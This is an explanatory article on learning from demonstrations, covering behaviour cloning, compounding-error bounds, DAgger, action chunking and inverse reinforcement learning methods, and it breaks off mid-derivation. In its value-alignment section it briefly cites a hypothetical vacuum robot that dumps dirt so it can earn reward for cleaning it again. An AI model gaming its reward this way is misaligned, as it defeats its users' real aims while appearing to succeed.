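# Learning objectives from human demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning and how much data they need

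## What it means to learn an objective from examples

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a person performs a task and a program learns from the recording. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually writes a reward function instead, a formula that scores what happens, and the program searches by trial and error for behaviour with a high total score. Some demonstration methods copy the person's actions. Others, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infer a reward function that would explain those actions. Engineers have applied these methods to cars and remote-controlled helicopters, and some AI safety researchers have hoped that IRL could give machines a usable description of what people value.

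Driving is the standard example of a task that people find easier to show than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of what a driver must balance on a highway, including a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither was confident he could specify those weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

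Later work on self-driving cars supports them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications. Thirteen rewarded both the outcomes people want from a drive and habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Rewarding such habits can make driving worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Most of the functions also failed other basic checks, for instance by ranking two drives in the opposite order to the one people would agree on. Knox and colleagues partly blamed the task of designing rewards: much of a drive's worth becomes clear only at its end, passengers, cyclists and regulators want different things, and the team found no research on how to measure whether a reward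 function serves these people's interests. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers of driving systems still pay too little attention to reward design.

Driving may be an unusually hard case. Arora and Doshi (2021) observe in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that a roughly specified reward is good enough in many domains. Abbeel and Ng wrote in a footnote to their argument that the reward function may often be easy to state in English, and that for a driver it might be "personal happiness". But in 2004 they could not turn those words into a function of the car's situation that an algorithm could use.

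### A van, a school and a ring road

The field's vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small map. A delivery van must get from a depot to a shop. It can go down a street with a school on it, which takes two one-minute moves, or use the ring road, which takes three.

The *state* is the van's position: depot, school street, ring road west, ring road north or shop. An *action* is a choice the driver has there, such as turning onto the ring road. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. On this map every action succeeds, but in a grid world that Abbeel and Ng used for testing, an action failed 30 per cent of the time and produced a random move.

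A *reward function* scores states or actions, and the objective is to maximise the sum of those scores over time. Suppose the delivery firm's function gives −1 for each move, −5 for entering the school street and +10 for reaching the shop. The school route scores a total of 10 − 2 − 5 = 3, and the ring road scores 10 − 3 = 7. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The best policy here begins by turning onto the ring road.

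States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later, but the van example doesn't need one. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in a task, which is three for a drive by the ring road.

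A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a person took in them. One drive gives three state-action pairs: at the depot, the driver turns onto the ring road; at ring road west, the driver carries on; at ring road north, the driver turns off for the shop. The person who supplies the recording is called the *expert*, regardless of skill. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program is given a reward and searches for a policy. Here it is given demonstrations instead of the reward.

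### Copying the policy or inferring the reward

A learner can get either a policy or a reward function from those recordings. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to copy the expert's policy, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state. Alternatively, the learner can infer a reward function, which in the van's case is a set of numbers for minutes, schools and arrivals, and a planning algorithm then computes a policy from it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert behaves that way. Because the inferred reward also leads to a policy, they count IRL as a form of imitation learning, as does much of the field.

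One advantage of inferring a reward is that a person can sometimes interpret it. For their 2004 paper, either Abbeel or Ng drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of several styles. Their algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for a considerate style and +0.234 for a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The signs fit the two styles, though the paper's theory does not guarantee that the algorithm recovers the driver's own weights.

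The choice between the two outputs matters most when the road layout changes. Suppose the council closes the exit from ring road north. A van following a copied policy still turns onto the ring road and tries to take the closed exit. No recording covers the detour or the school street, so the recordings don't determine what the policy does there. With the reward function, the van can plan again on the new map without new demonstrations. If the detour adds two minutes, the ring road earns 10 − 5 = 5, which still beats the school street's 3. If it adds five, the ring road earns only 2 and the van should go past the school.

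Researchers have run this test in simulation. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which a point learns to cross a simple maze, and the experimenters then move the central wall so that it must take a different path. New policies trained on the learned reward came close to the expert's score in all five trials. *OPIRL* (2021) reports a similar maze experiment in which copied policies did poorly. The comparison is a little uneven, because the reward was used to train a new policy in the altered maze, while the copied policy ran unchanged. But it fairly reflects how a learned reward transfers, since the reward is useful in a new place only to someone who can plan or train there.

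Some inferred rewards also failed in the *OPIRL* experiment, where the rival IRL algorithms did not reach near-optimal performance after the maze changed. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. Many reward functions account for the same behaviour, and some simply reward whatever the expert did on the old map. A reward of +1 for turning onto the ring road fits the van's recorded drive perfectly, but it would send the van to the closed exit. An inferred reward therefore carries over to a new map only to the extent that the learner has separated the driver's aim from the roads the driver took.

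### From ALVINN to the inverse problem

A well-known forerunner of the copying approach is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Abbeel and Ng cite the first ALVINN paper, which Pomerleau presented in 1988, among methods that mimic a demonstrator, although the network did not quite do that. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau hoped the network would later learn from a human driver, but he saw that it would need examples of how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a good driver seldom provides.

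Two years later, Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn a road from about five minutes of a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, and could then drive at up to 20. The person's driving didn't show how to recover after straying, so software shifted and rotated each camera image as if the van had strayed, and corrected the steering direction to match.

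The same paper contains an early example of a copied policy failing in a new situation. The network drove well along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. When it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied mostly on the position of the ditch. The road and the aim of staying on it were the same in both directions, but nothing in the recordings had trained the network to rely on the road's edges rather than the ditch.

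A decade after ALVINN, Russell (1998) proposed the inverse problem of recovering the reward from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable.

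In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turned the proposal into three methods. Two are for a learner that knows the expert's entire policy, and the third is for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite set of trajectories. All three face the obstacle that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of these functions is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good.

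AI safety researchers took up the inverse problem because of what can go wrong when a capable machine pursues a badly stated goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who set a machine to work and cannot easily interfere with it afterwards need to be certain that they have given it the purpose they "really desire". People are bad at stating what they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. If people misstate their objectives but still act on them, a machine might do better to infer the objectives from their actions. This makes IRL attractive for value alignment, the problem of giving a machine objectives that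 match those of the people around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought there were two flaws in simply having a robot learn its owner's reward function and adopt it as its own. First, a robot whose owner wants coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have it. This is easy to repair by making the robot's objective to maximize the owner's reward. Second, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but someone who is trying to teach will often act differently.

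### Counting demonstrations

Whether demonstrations are expensive depends partly on the unit used to count them. Researchers use at least three: state-action pairs, whole trajectories and hours of recording.

Two of the drives above show how much a comparison of data sizes can depend on the unit. In Pomerleau's training run, a person drove for about five minutes while the system recorded roughly 50 camera images. Shifting and rotating turned each image into 15 training examples, so the network trained on about 750. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a person drove for two minutes while the computer recorded the state ten times a second, which gave 1,200 samples. Each drive counts as one trajectory, but Pomerleau's lasted about two and a half times as long, and Abbeel and Ng's produced about 24 times as many recorded states.

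No general rule converts one of these units into another. Recording a drive at 20 samples a second instead of ten would double the number of state-action pairs but add almost no information, because neighbouring moments look alike. Pomerleau worried that a long run of similar images from a straight stretch of road could make the network lose its ability to take a bend. N trajectories of H steps contain N × H pairs, but far fewer than N × H independent pieces of evidence. A new trajectory usually brings a new starting point or new traffic, which is one reason why theoretical guarantees, including the one that Abbeel and Ng proved, tend to be stated in trajectories. But one trajectory may be three moves long and another 1,200. Hours most closely reflect the cost of the demonstrator's time, but they are a poor guide to how varied the recording is. Some recordings, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis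 note, show where the expert went but not the actions that led there, so a learner can have hours of material and no state-action pairs.

The value of a demonstration depends on which possible objectives it rules out. If the driver chose well, the van's single drive by the ring road shows only that passing the school is worse than losing one minute. On the new map, with its two-minute detour, going round takes three minutes longer than the school street, and the recording doesn't show whether the driver would accept that. A second demonstration could show this if the driver faced that choice. The driver could also say, "Go round, unless it takes more than five minutes longer." For that sentence to help, the van's software has to connect the words to the places on its map, an ability it must have learned from some kind of data. This raises the question of how much a person has to show a machine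 and how much they could say instead.

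## Copying actions, and how small mistakes grow

Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, which means it fits a model to examples with known answers, in this case the expert's actions. The model doesn't practise the task while it trains. How many demonstrations it needs depends largely on what happens after a mistake, and theorists have reached very different answers for different kinds of task.

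### From recordings to a running policy

The dataset consists of state-action pairs (s, a) from n demonstrations of H steps each. The model, now usually a neural network, takes a state and outputs a probability π(a | s) for each possible action.

Training adjusts the model to lower its *log loss*, which for a single pair is −log π(a | s). Suppose a driver at the depot turned onto the ring road. If the model gives this turn a probability of 0.5, its loss on that pair is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The losses along a trajectory add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would have chosen all of the expert's actions. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the one that makes the recordings most likely. For steering angles and other continuous actions, programmers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions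 instead.

After training, the policy runs on its own. It receives a state and selects an action, which leads to a new state that becomes the next input. The usual guarantees of supervised learning assume that a model will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that imitation breaks this assumption, because the policy's own actions affect which states it reaches later. If the delivery van's policy takes one wrong turn, the van arrives at the school street, which no recording covers. The policy's accuracy on the ring road is little guide to what it will do there, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was, an effect called compounding error.

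### One per cent over 100 steps

A policy that picks the wrong action only 1 per cent of the time will still make at least one mistake in about 63 per cent of 100-step runs, because the chance of making none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

The loss from those mistakes depends on whether the learner can recover. If it gets back on course at once, it loses one step per mistake, so the average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. If it can never get back, it loses every step from the first mistake onwards. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average loss of about 37 steps.

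| Error rate per step | Steps in the task | Average steps lost, instant repair | Average steps lost, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the loss if the learner corrects each mistake immediately. Without correction, the loss nearly quadruples when errors are rare, but only triples at an error rate of 1 per cent, because most of the longer runs fail well before the end.

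Ross and Bagnell proved that growth with the square of the horizon is the worst that can happen. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of following policy π for H steps. Write π* for the expert's policy and π̂ for the learner's. Let ε be the learner's error rate, averaged over the steps of the task, in the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

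The proof compares the learner and the expert when they start in the same state and face the same random outcomes. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The chance that they first choose different actions at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's states. From then on, the learner can incur an extra cost of at most 1 on each of the H − t + 1 remaining steps, including the step of the mistake. The expected extra cost is then at most Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H. None of the multipliers is larger than H, and the error rates add up to Hε, so the total is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

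In the example the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, the entire task, but the actual average was 37 because the example spreads its errors evenly. A policy that always went wrong at the first step and never at the other 99 would also average 1 per cent, and if it couldn't recover, it would lose all 100 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct item before it. With an error rate of 1 per cent in training, his formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items once the program has to predict from its own previous predictions.

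Because the bound grows with the square of the task's length, a learner needs a quarter of the error rate to keep the same guarantee on a task twice as long. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, that takes four times as many demonstrations.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Sometimes more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Ross and colleagues used a person's driving to train a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. The program was a simple linear controller that steered using the colours of an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples, but extra laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and they didn't show how to recover from the program's mistakes.

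The team's remedy was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained policy then drives while the expert states the right action for each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the programmer keeps whichever policy did best in validation. The expert can share control in the early rounds, when a poor policy might reach situations that a better one never would, but letting the policy do all the driving after the first round often worked best.

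After five rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that shifts control gradually from the expert to the learner, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of getting free from one. A policy copied from it would often get stuck against an obstacle, and more recordings from the planner made no difference. Under DAgger, the policy got stuck in the early rounds, the planner labelled those moments, and later policies learned to get out. Pomerleau had dealt with the same lack of recovery examples by shifting his camera images and calculating the correction. DAgger gets the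 correction from the expert, so it also works where nobody can calculate one.

How much this helps depends on *recoverability*, which Ross and colleagues measure by u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has error rate ε on the states its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uHε. The bound comes from replacing the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting with the last step. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and there are H replacements, which gives uHε.

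When an expert could undo any mistake within a few steps, such as a car drifting towards the kerb, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to H. If a mistake can't be undone, such as driving over a cliff, u can be as large as H. The bound is then H²ε again, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning. The racing game was a fairly easy test in this respect, because it put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall.

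DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, and its ε is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the states collected. More rounds will not help a controller that is too simple to represent both normal driving and recovery. In practice, the expert must be available throughout training and must judge the right steering without feeling the car respond. Someone must also let a half-trained policy drive, which is much riskier in a van than in a game.

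### A bound without the horizon

The calculation behind H²ε assumes that the error rate stays fixed as the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations contain more examples, and if the same policy is used at every step, all of them help to train it. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra used this to show that plain behaviour cloning with log loss can have a guarantee that doesn't explicitly depend on the horizon.

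Their result concerns *regret*, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

R log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. Π is the set of policies the program chooses from, and |Π| is its size. For a fixed δ, the regret falls as R log|Π|/n. The demonstrations must be independent, and the expert's policy must be in Π and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.

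A simplified version of the argument, in which every candidate policy is deterministic too, shows why the bound does not depend on the horizon. A candidate that contradicts even one recorded action gives that action zero probability, so its log loss is infinite and the program rejects it. If a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is then at most |Π|e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops to δ when p reaches log(|Π|/δ)/n. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most that fraction of runs. Each such run loses at most R, so the average loss per run is at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n, however long the runs are.

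With a million candidate policies and δ at 5 per cent, 168 demonstrations are enough to reduce the fraction of runs that go astray to 10 per cent, and 1,680 are enough to reduce it to 1 per cent. These figures are the same whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The bound can still depend on the horizon through R or |Π|. If the van earns a single point for arriving, R is 1 and the bound doesn't change with the length of the drive. If it can earn up to a point at every step, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H. Also using a separate policy for each step makes the growth quadratic, because the logarithm of the number of combinations is H times as large as for one step, so it matters that the steps share parameters. A longer task may also involve more kinds of situation and so need a larger set of policies, which would increase log|Π|.

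Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They rescaled the rewards so that longer runs could not have a higher total reward. As the horizon grew, regret stayed the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, accept this result for discrete actions, such as words or chess moves. They argue that it depends on the learner matching the expert exactly, which a learner can't do when actions are continuous.

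### Actions that nobody can copy exactly

If a driver holds the wheel at 3.172 degrees and the copied policy turns it to 3.169, this counts as a mistake in the earlier proofs, and the policy makes one at practically every step. In a simple example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the expert's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, with a slope never steeper than 1. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but its chance of producing exactly the right value at a new point can still be zero. The proofs of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster, Block and Misra both follow the learner until it first departs from the expert. With continuous actions, it departs at the first step, so the outcome depends on whether small deviations then shrink or grow.

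Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small mistakes can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, as it does for a marble in a bowl. They constructed tasks that are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, and in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to about εₙ with n demonstrations. Yet for any method that returns a "simple" policy, the error in use on at least one of these tasks is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × εₙ, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If εₙ falls as 1/n, offsetting this factor at 100 steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations.

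A simple policy here is one that is smooth, depends only on the present state, and has the same amount of randomness, if any, in every state. The experts in these tasks are also simple. The result holds for any learning method, including inverse reinforcement learning, provided that the program learns only from the recordings and cannot try actions in the environment.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert who keeps it stable. In the demonstrations neither expert strays sideways, and along the path they follow, the two systems and their experts behave identically, so the learner can't tell which system it is in. With limited data, the learner makes some small error that pushes it sideways, where no recording shows how to react. Because its policy is smooth, its reaction to a small deviation is roughly proportional to the deviation, with constant of proportionality *a*.

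For one setting of the paper's construction, each step multiplies the sideways deviation by 1.2 + a in the first system and by a − 0.95 in the second. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, so a must be between −2.2 and −0.2 in the first system and between −0.05 and 1.95 in the second. No value of a satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5 per cent a step in either system, or by a factor of nearly 1,400 over 100 steps.

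Both systems are stable when left alone, but the experts do act in the recorded states. Copying their actions cancels a link between forward and sideways motion, and without that link the first system is no longer stable by itself. The argument would fail if the learner knew the dynamics, because it could then limit itself to policies that are stable in the system it actually has.

Simulations of the construction showed the same result. As training went on, a policy trained to copy the expert with squared error got better at predicting held-out expert actions but performed worse when used. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these didn't build up, and random actions eventually performed better than every learned policy.

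All this is a worst case, and it doesn't always occur with continuous actions. In Walker2d, which has continuous actions, regret did not rise with the horizon. The outlook is worse for systems that are unstable without an expert at the controls. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some of these systems, the error of any method that learns only from the expert's recordings grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ, again up to a ceiling, even if the policy has memory or uses cleverly chosen randomness.

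### Chunks, randomness and wider recordings

Robot engineers were already using several techniques that avoid simple policies. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries them out without checking the state in between. In a stable system, this can reduce errors, because the harm comes from the policy repeatedly reacting to its own deviations. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy doesn't react, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation.

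Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this into a guarantee. If the system is stable when left alone, the learned policy is stable in the dynamics it implicitly assumes, and the chunks are long enough, then the policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon. The chunks can be quite short because the required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability.

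They tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, using 100 expert trajectories. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long sequences but carrying out only the first action of each did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that chunking works mainly by teaching the network to plan ahead. The arm suited the method because the policy only chose positions for the hand, while a fast low-level controller moved the hand there and corrected for disturbances. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking badly hurt performance.

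*Diffusion policies*, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, may help for a different reason. Engineers usually justify them by their ability to represent several ways of doing the same task. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that they can also help when the expert has only one way, because their randomness can vary with the state. In a simplified version of the two-systems problem, one of two opposite corrections cancels a deviation completely, but the learner has no information about which one. A policy that picks between them at random has an even chance of removing the deviation at each step. Deviations that survive grow quickly, but only about one in a thousand lasts ten steps. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning in their simulations, and adding chunks improved them further. Simchowitz and colleagues treat this as preliminary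 evidence, and it comes from a system they designed to be hard.

The other approach is to change the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that even plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out around the usual path and the expert can steady the system. Zhang and colleagues studied an easy way to get such data. While the expert acts, a program adds small random disturbances to the actions as the robot carries them out. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, so it shows how the expert responds to being knocked off course. When a policy is trained on an even mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations, its error in use grows at most linearly with the horizon, as long as the system and the policies are smooth. This holds even for systems that would be unstable without the expert.

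In HalfCheetah the disturbances improved performance about as much as DAgger did, although the program collected all its data at the start and never asked the expert about the learner's mistakes. When the recordings kept the disturbed actions instead of the expert's intended ones, large disturbances ruined the policy. The experts in these tests were trained programs, which respond to a disturbance the same way every time, but a person may not. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

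### Why text is easier to copy than movement

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed list, so it can choose exactly the token that a human writer chose. The next state is then the same as the writer's, because the state is just the text so far. Adding a token also has the same known effect every time. A robot can't reproduce a movement exactly, and it often can't predict precisely how its arm or the object in its grip will respond.

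Extra demonstrations therefore help differently with text and movement. Each further text example lowers the chance that the model leaves the writer's path at all, and the amount needed for a given accuracy does not have to rise steeply with the length of the passage. A learner copying movement leaves the path immediately, and a thousand flawless recordings may not show how to return to it. A smaller set that includes disturbances and recoveries can help more, and so can a better low-level controller, which requires no new demonstrations.

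Errors can also compound in text. The bound of Foster, Block and Misra requires a deterministic demonstrator, which human writers are not, and a model that puts a false line into a proof may never recover from it. Rounding movements to a fixed list of values makes them discrete, but it doesn't make them as easy to imitate as text. It leaves a small error at each step, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also grow exponentially.

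## Working back from choices to a reward function

Behaviour cloning needs only the recordings, while inverse reinforcement learning also needs a way to find out what behaviour a candidate reward would produce, either from a model of how actions change the state or by practising in the environment. Most methods also use a list of features that the expert might care about, and all of them assume something about how the expert chooses. A program can then compare the behaviour that a candidate reward produces with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the reward until the two match. The main methods differ in how they define a match and in how much planning they require.

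### Rewards under which the expert is right

The first method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the expert's complete policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, and returns a reward for each state.

Let R be the list of rewards. Let P_E be the table of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, and P_a the table when the action is a in every state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so V = R + γP_E V. Solving this gives V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, or P_E V ≥ P_a V. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold in every state and for every action a:

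(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Everything in front of R comes from the inputs, so each state and alternative action together give one linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy. Many lists of rewards satisfy them all, so Ng and Russell chose the rewards that maximise

Σₛ minₐ [(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to the inequalities and to a limit on the size of each reward. The first sum favours rewards under which the expert's action is clearly better than the next best one. The second, weighted by λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe both preferences as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique answer.

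The van's map shows how much depends on those choices. Suppose the driver chooses a route only at the depot and the drive ends at the shop, so no discount is needed. The ring road is optimal if R(ring road west) + R(ring road north) ≥ R(school street). The shop's reward cancels out because both routes end there. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1 and λ is between 0 and 1, the linear programme returns +1 for each ring-road state, −1 for the school street and 0 for the shop. This reward fully explains the recorded drive, but a van that maximised it and could circle the ring road would do so forever and never make the delivery.

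For a learner with only recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell replaced the separate reward for each state with a weighted sum of features. Their program repeatedly compared the expert with the policies it had already generated. In the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) judged this version not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### Matching the expert's totals

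Abbeel and Ng kept the repeated comparison but stopped requiring the reward to be correct. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The features φ might record whether the car has just hit another one, or which lane it is in. For any policy π, they defined the *feature expectations*

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

which are the discounted totals of each feature in an average run. The expected total reward of the policy is then w · μ(π). If two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, their total rewards differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are, as long as the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. A learner that matches the expert's totals will therefore do about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never finds out what that standard is.

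The program estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, and then runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

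Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends, and that for a given accuracy the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The loop returns a collection of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the expert. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's.

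Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. It needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions, because it had 64 weights to learn. It needed fewer still when it was given the locations of the rewarded blocks in advance. They also proved a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, which depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The comparison favours their method in one respect, because the program was given the transition probabilities and could plan with them.

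In the driving simulator, the car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The simulator used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. For each of five driving styles, the program ran 30 rounds of the loop on the two-minute recording, and Abbeel and Ng then picked a policy by inspection. The policies reproduced every style recognisably, though not exactly. For example, the driver who was trying to hit other cars spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent of the time there.

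The fifth style shows the difference between matching behaviour and finding the reward. The driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned policy did the same. The middle lane had a sensible weight of +0.81, but the weights were −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and only about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. Nothing in the driver's brief explains these differences. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a car that planned with these lane weights would prefer driving off the road to using either open lane.

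Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog, suggests thinking of the inferred reward as a classifier that tells the person's runs from the program's. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. Collecting stars then becomes the best sign that a player is human. The program tries to collect stars it can't get and may end with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the program can find the best policy for any weights.

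Christiano also argues that the method can never do better than the expert. This is true of the random mixture, which matches the expert's totals, but a single policy picked from the collection might do better.

### Making better routes more likely

Matching the totals still leaves a choice, because many different mixtures of behaviour have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy is the standard measure of spread. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory ζ under this distribution is

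P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here f_ζ is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.72) times as likely. The expert is thus Boltzmann-rational in choosing between whole trajectories. The model therefore allows for suboptimal demonstrations, which would violate Ng and Russell's inequalities.

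Suppose a driver can make a trip in 20 minutes on a toll road or in 30 minutes on a free one, and takes the toll road on 80 per cent of trips. Let m be the weight on a minute and c the weight on the toll, both as costs. The toll road has a reward of −20m − c and the free road −30m, so the model makes the toll road exp(10m − c) times as likely as the free one. The driver chose it four times as often. Therefore

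10m − c = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A program finds such weights by making the demonstrations as likely as possible. The slope of their average log probability with respect to the weights has a simple form:

slope = observed feature totals − expected feature totals.

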